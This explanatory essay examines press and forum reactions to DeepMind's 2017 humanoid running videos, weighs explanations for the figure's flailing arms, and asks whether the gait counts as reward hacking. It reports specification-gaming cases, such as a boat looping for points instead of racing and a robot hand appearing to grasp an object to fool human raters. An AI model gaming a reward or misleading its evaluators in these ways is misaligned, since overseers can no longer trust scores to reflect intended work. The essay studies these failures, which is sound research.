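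Engadget's reporter made a similar assumption more soberly, writing that much of the time the movement that gives "the most efficient solution" doesn't look natural. The reporter also suggested that future robots need not be limited to human-like movement, which is reasonable. But a trained gait is only the best one that a particular run found. The humanoids differed in final score as well as in gait, so at least some of them were moving in ways that scored lower than the alternatives under DeepMind's own reward.

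### What the coverage left out

DeepMind's researchers openly acknowledged the odd gaits in both the blog post and the paper. SiliconANGLE's reporter followed the blog post closely and quoted its phrase "looks human-like" about the motion-capture humanoids, but left out the nearby remark that the others often didn't. The articles from Neowin, Futurism, SiliconANGLE and the World Economic Forum don't mention that gaits varied from one training run to the next, or that DeepMind had selected the clips.

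The Jersey Evening Post's *Google's DeepMind AI has taught itself to walk* came closer to the researchers' argument than most coverage. It quoted them as saying that jumping and crouching are among the skills "for which designing a sensible reward is not easy", and that a more complex environment may make learning easier. The Verge also explained that the difficult terrain was what made the work new. Both passages address why the figure jumps, but not why it flails its arms.

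Fewer people formed their own view of the videos than the number of headlines suggests. Tech Insider, whose video reached many of these readers, called the result "as impressive as it is goofy" in a caption that WizTracker's *Google's DeepMind AI Just Taught Itself To Walk* (2017) reproduces with the date 12 July. Cosmos' *Watch an artificial intelligence learn to walk* (2017) carried the same caption word for word six days later. MobileSyrup credited Engadget, Neowin listed The Verge among its sources, and both Digital Journal and Science Space & Robots drew on a report by ExtremeTech. Several outlets that call a gait hilarious may therefore be repeating one journalist.

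A few writers treated the funny videos as a warning. Open Culture's *Google's DeepMind AI Teaches Itself to Walk, and the Results Are Kooky* (2017) told readers that an AI able to learn walking in hours could take their jobs in a matter of years. The training took more computation than "hours" suggests. Irpan notes that DeepMind used 64 workers, which he takes to be one processor each, for more than 100 hours. That is about 6,400 processor hours, or almost nine months on a single processor. The figure practised only on obstacle courses, so its training speed is weak evidence about jobs either way.

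### Why viewers thought the arms waved

On the evening of 13 July, in the MetaFilter thread *Maybe Don't Force Your Rapidly Developing AI to Play QWOP?*, a commenter called Countess Elena asked why the figure had learned to wave its arms when human runners keep theirs "as tight as possible". Runners don't quite do that, since they swing their arms. Over the next day, other commenters offered at least seven explanations for the waving. The table compares these, and one guess about the knees, with the evidence.

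| Guess | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Waving doesn't tire the figure | The body never tires, but the reward did charge for effort: pushing every arm motor to its limit would cost a fast runner about 3% of its points |
| The simulation has no air resistance | Drag on a fast-moving forearm would add only about 1% of what a shoulder motor can produce |
| The waving is left over from early training | The small effort penalty would remove a useless habit slowly, but nobody has retrained this humanoid with locked arms to check |
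| The arms help with balance | Yu and colleagues trained a humanoid that swung its arms against its legs when running; DeepMind did not test whether its own needed its arms |
| The arms act as whiskers or bumpers | The humanoid sensed obstacles through a grid of ground heights, and DeepMind lists no contact sensors on its hands |
| The arms are limp and the body shakes them | DeepMind's later model has loose shoulders and elbows, so this could explain flapping, though not arms that stay overhead |
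| Training got stuck in a local optimum | Heess and colleagues suspected this as well, where gaits also differed in learning speed and score |
| The figure feels no pain in its knees | Schumacher and colleagues found that leg movement in their muscle-driven bodies was least human-like without a penalty for pain |

The guess about fatigue was the most popular, and people made it independently in other places. Open Culture's only commenter wrote that the AI had lacked "an energy expenditure law of some sort". A commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Google's DeepMind AI Just Taught Itself To Walk*, thought the humanoid needed an energy constraint "to look less like monty python". Science Space & Robots observed that arms held overhead would not be very energy efficient. The humanoid did have little reason to save effort, but its reward already included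 a constraint of this kind, and a larger one would not necessarily have made it move naturally. Chaikovskaya and colleagues' robot still looked unnatural under a relatively large torque penalty when it had no examples to imitate.

The MetaFilter user who first proposed fatigue had doubts by the next morning. Sprinters don't wave their arms either, the user wrote, so fatigue was probably not the only explanation for the gait. The user also asked whether DeepMind was "even optimizing for speed". The reward did favor speed, usually up to a cap of 4 m/s, which is a good running pace but well under half the speed of a top sprinter. An arm action that helps only at higher speeds would therefore have earned no extra reward.

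A user called darkstar, who had simulated molecules on a supercomputer in the late 1980s, compared the flailing to a problem in those simulations. Once a molecule happened into a slightly more stable shape, the simulation would keep refining that shape, even though a very different one would have been more stable. Similarly, an early flail of the arms might have helped a little, and training might then have made many small improvements to the flailing. Darkstar suggested that the program could get past this only by returning to an earlier point and deliberately choosing an option that looked worse.

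Another commenter replied that DeepMind had trained many models with different seeds, which helps with this problem because a new run can start in a better place. The results partly support this, since the team got good-looking humanoids on every terrain. The same commenter mistakenly believed that the training involved some simulated lookahead before each decision, which would help the humanoid avoid obvious traps. The policy turns what the figure senses directly into a motor command, without trying out alternatives first. Irpan describes a 2012 system that does look ahead, in which Tassa and colleagues controlled simulated bodies by planning each movement in the simulator as they went along, in close to real time and with no training. Irpan thought the results compared well with DeepMind's.

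On Hacker News, one viewer recalled a 2013 video in which simulated figures moved much more smoothly, and attributed the difference to simulated muscles and nerves. Later work by Schumacher and colleagues is consistent with that explanation, but doesn't show that muscles alone account for the smoother movement.

### Thirty commenters

About 30 people commented in the MetaFilter thread, and eight of them tried to explain the arms. The largest Hacker News discussion of Tech Insider's video drew 27 points and five comments. People who found the arms unremarkable had little reason to comment, and each site has its own habits and humour. The comments are a good source for the explanations that occurred to viewers, but they can't show how common each one was among viewers in general.

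Votes on comments don't reliably show what people made of the video. On MetaFilter, the most popular explanation, with 14 favourites, was that the simulation had left out how quickly "a silly person" tires. But that comment was posted 13 minutes after the thread opened and is also a joke, so readers may have favourited it because they saw it early or found it funny. Two comments that offered no explanation got 15 favourites each. One commenter imagined the figure whooping as it ran, and the other announced the start of the AI apocalypse. View counts would be no better, because they show only that people played the video.

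The commenters also disagreed about the mood of the videos. One found the flapping arms gleeful, and another found the whole thing "frankly terrifying". A third objected to the thread's title, writing "Rapidly developing AI my arse." In rating studies, everyone answers the same question about the same clips, so the results show more reliably how natural viewers find a gait. However, these studies used humanoids other than DeepMind's.

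Movement is also hard to judge from a video. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the ones where it seemed closer to grasping an object. The program used their choices as its reward. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the researchers had to add visual cues to make depth easier to judge. The viewers knew what they were looking for and still misjudged it. People who watched DeepMind's humanoid for a minute could see that its arms looked strange, but could not tell whether the arms were keeping it upright.

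People still expect a learned walk to look wrong. In 80 Level's *AI Teaches Itself to Walk Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the maker of a video about a simulated character called Albert complains that every such video he has seen shows either a "weird, non-human" walk or one trained on motion capture. He set out to get a proper walk using only rewards and punishments. Real robots can now draw the opposite reaction. XPeng's humanoid robot IRON reportedly walked so much like a person that some viewers suspected a person was inside. Their reaction doesn't show how XPeng trained the robot or whether they would like to work beside it.

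### What researchers took the videos to show

Heess and colleagues saw the videos as evidence that varied terrain can replace much of a hand-designed reward. To them, the jump over the hurdle was the important part, and the flailing arms were a side effect that they acknowledged but did not dwell on.

Yu and colleagues wanted realistic animation, so they set a different standard. They granted that several algorithms could produce a running controller from a simple reward, but wrote that the resulting motions "usually look nothing like a real runner". By that standard, the humanoid has partly failed even if it clears every hurdle.

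Irpan calls the results in DeepMind's videos "super cool" and says he was surprised that deep reinforcement learning could learn these gaits at all, but he complains about the amount of computing they took. He uses other examples to discuss badly designed rewards and local optima. He says that reward hacking is the exception and poor local optima are the common case, but he is writing about the field in general and never applies this to the arm movements in DeepMind's videos.

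One of his other examples is closer to a whirling arm than the upside-down HalfCheetah is. In a task called Reacher, a two-jointed arm is supposed to bring its tip to a target. In one run, the network's random starting values happened to produce extreme commands, so the arm spun at nearly full force. Stopping it would have taken several braking actions in a row, and the program never happened to try them. The spinning arm scored badly because it was nowhere near the target. A humanoid whirling its arm would have much less to gain by stopping. Running three arm motors at full effort would lower its score by 0.06 points per step, the same as slowing down by 0.06 m/s. Whirling could therefore start with the random values and persist for a long time.

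*AI Finds A Way*, the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues, puts more emphasis on rewards and rules. Dharna and colleagues argue that most reward functions have loopholes, that experienced developers have learned to expect them, and that a new objective should remain suspect even after long testing. They describe learning programs that "hack an underspecified reward or unarticulated constraint". They classify their example of odd walking, the humanoid that travels without using its feet, as a case involving constraints. "Hack" is a strong word for that case, since Batra and colleagues had deliberately removed the rule against falling.

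Irpan disagrees with Dharna and colleagues less than their general statements suggest. He estimates how often each kind of failure occurs in practice, based on experience rather than a count. Dharna and colleagues chose their cases for being surprising, so their collection doesn't show whether loopholes are more common than poor searches. Irpan also combines the two ideas at times, since he likes to picture deep reinforcement learning as a demon that deliberately misreads the reward while it looks for the laziest local optimum.

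### Is it reward hacking?

The humanoid moved forward, as its designers wanted, and crossed the obstacles. Whether its arm flailing counts as reward hacking depends on which of the existing definitions one uses.

To Irpan, the term implies a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer intended. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. A program trained on the game's score drove in circles in a lagoon, hitting three targets that kept reappearing, instead of finishing the race. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into others, but it still scored 20% higher than human players on average. Nobody has shown anything comparable for the waving humanoid, and DeepMind did not report whether its odd runners outscored its good-looking ones.

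*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* comes closest to such a comparison. In its viewer study, the less human-like humanoid had the higher return. But the researchers trained the two humanoids differently, so the difference in return may have little to do with style.

Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking more broadly, as any effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Whether flailing arms qualify then depends on what they do. If they steady the runner, they help it earn reward in an unintended way and would qualify, although a person's arm swing does the same job and nobody would call that a hack. If they only flap, they earn nothing, and the definition doesn't cover them.

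Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define their term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome". Dharna and colleagues, who include Krakovna, treat specification gaming and reward hacking as the same thing. Whether the humanoid's flailing fits the definition depends on whose intention counts. Heess and colleagues at DeepMind intended the humanoid to get across difficult ground, and it did, so for them the policy was a success. The same policy would be specification gaming for an animator who used the same reward but wanted a believable runner.

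Krakovna also maintains a public list of examples, some of which involve simulated bodies that were meant to walk or jump. In one, creatures slide along the ground by clipping one leg into another, which produces a force only because of a quirk in the simulated physics. In another, creatures evolved for jumping were scored on the height of the block that started nearest the ground, so they grew into a tall pole and fell over. Neither kind of creature makes the intended movement, whereas DeepMind's humanoid does run and jump, which is a good reason to put its flailing arms in a separate category.

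Dharna and colleagues also suggest judging a failure by its repair. The reward was at fault if the designer has to change what earns reward, and the simulation was at fault if the designer has to fix a bug or enforce a rule in it. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy. In one of their cases, StarCraft agents ran out of the area where the program controlled them, so that the game's own competent AI took over the fighting. Dharna and colleagues file this case under environments because the researchers closed the gap in the environment. It would have gone under rewards if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving.

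The test breaks down on the arms, because several repairs are available:

- Stronger penalties, like those of Seo and colleagues, change the reward.
- Muscles that tire would change the simulated body.
- Different starting poses, like those of Merel and colleagues, change only the search.

One odd gait could therefore end up under three headings, according to which repair a researcher happened to try first.

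It is more useful to ask whether the score can still be trusted. The CoastRunners score was misleading because the boat scored highly without ever finishing the race. In DeepMind's study, a high return did mean that the humanoid had travelled a long way at a good speed, although it didn't measure how the figure looked on the way. "An omission in the reward" is the most accurate label when a flailing humanoid scores as well as those that flail less, and "unfinished training" fits better when it scores clearly lower. The distinction matters for fixing the gait. A penalty on arm movement may be enough for a high-scoring humanoid, but it could leave a low-scoring one running slowly with quieter arms.
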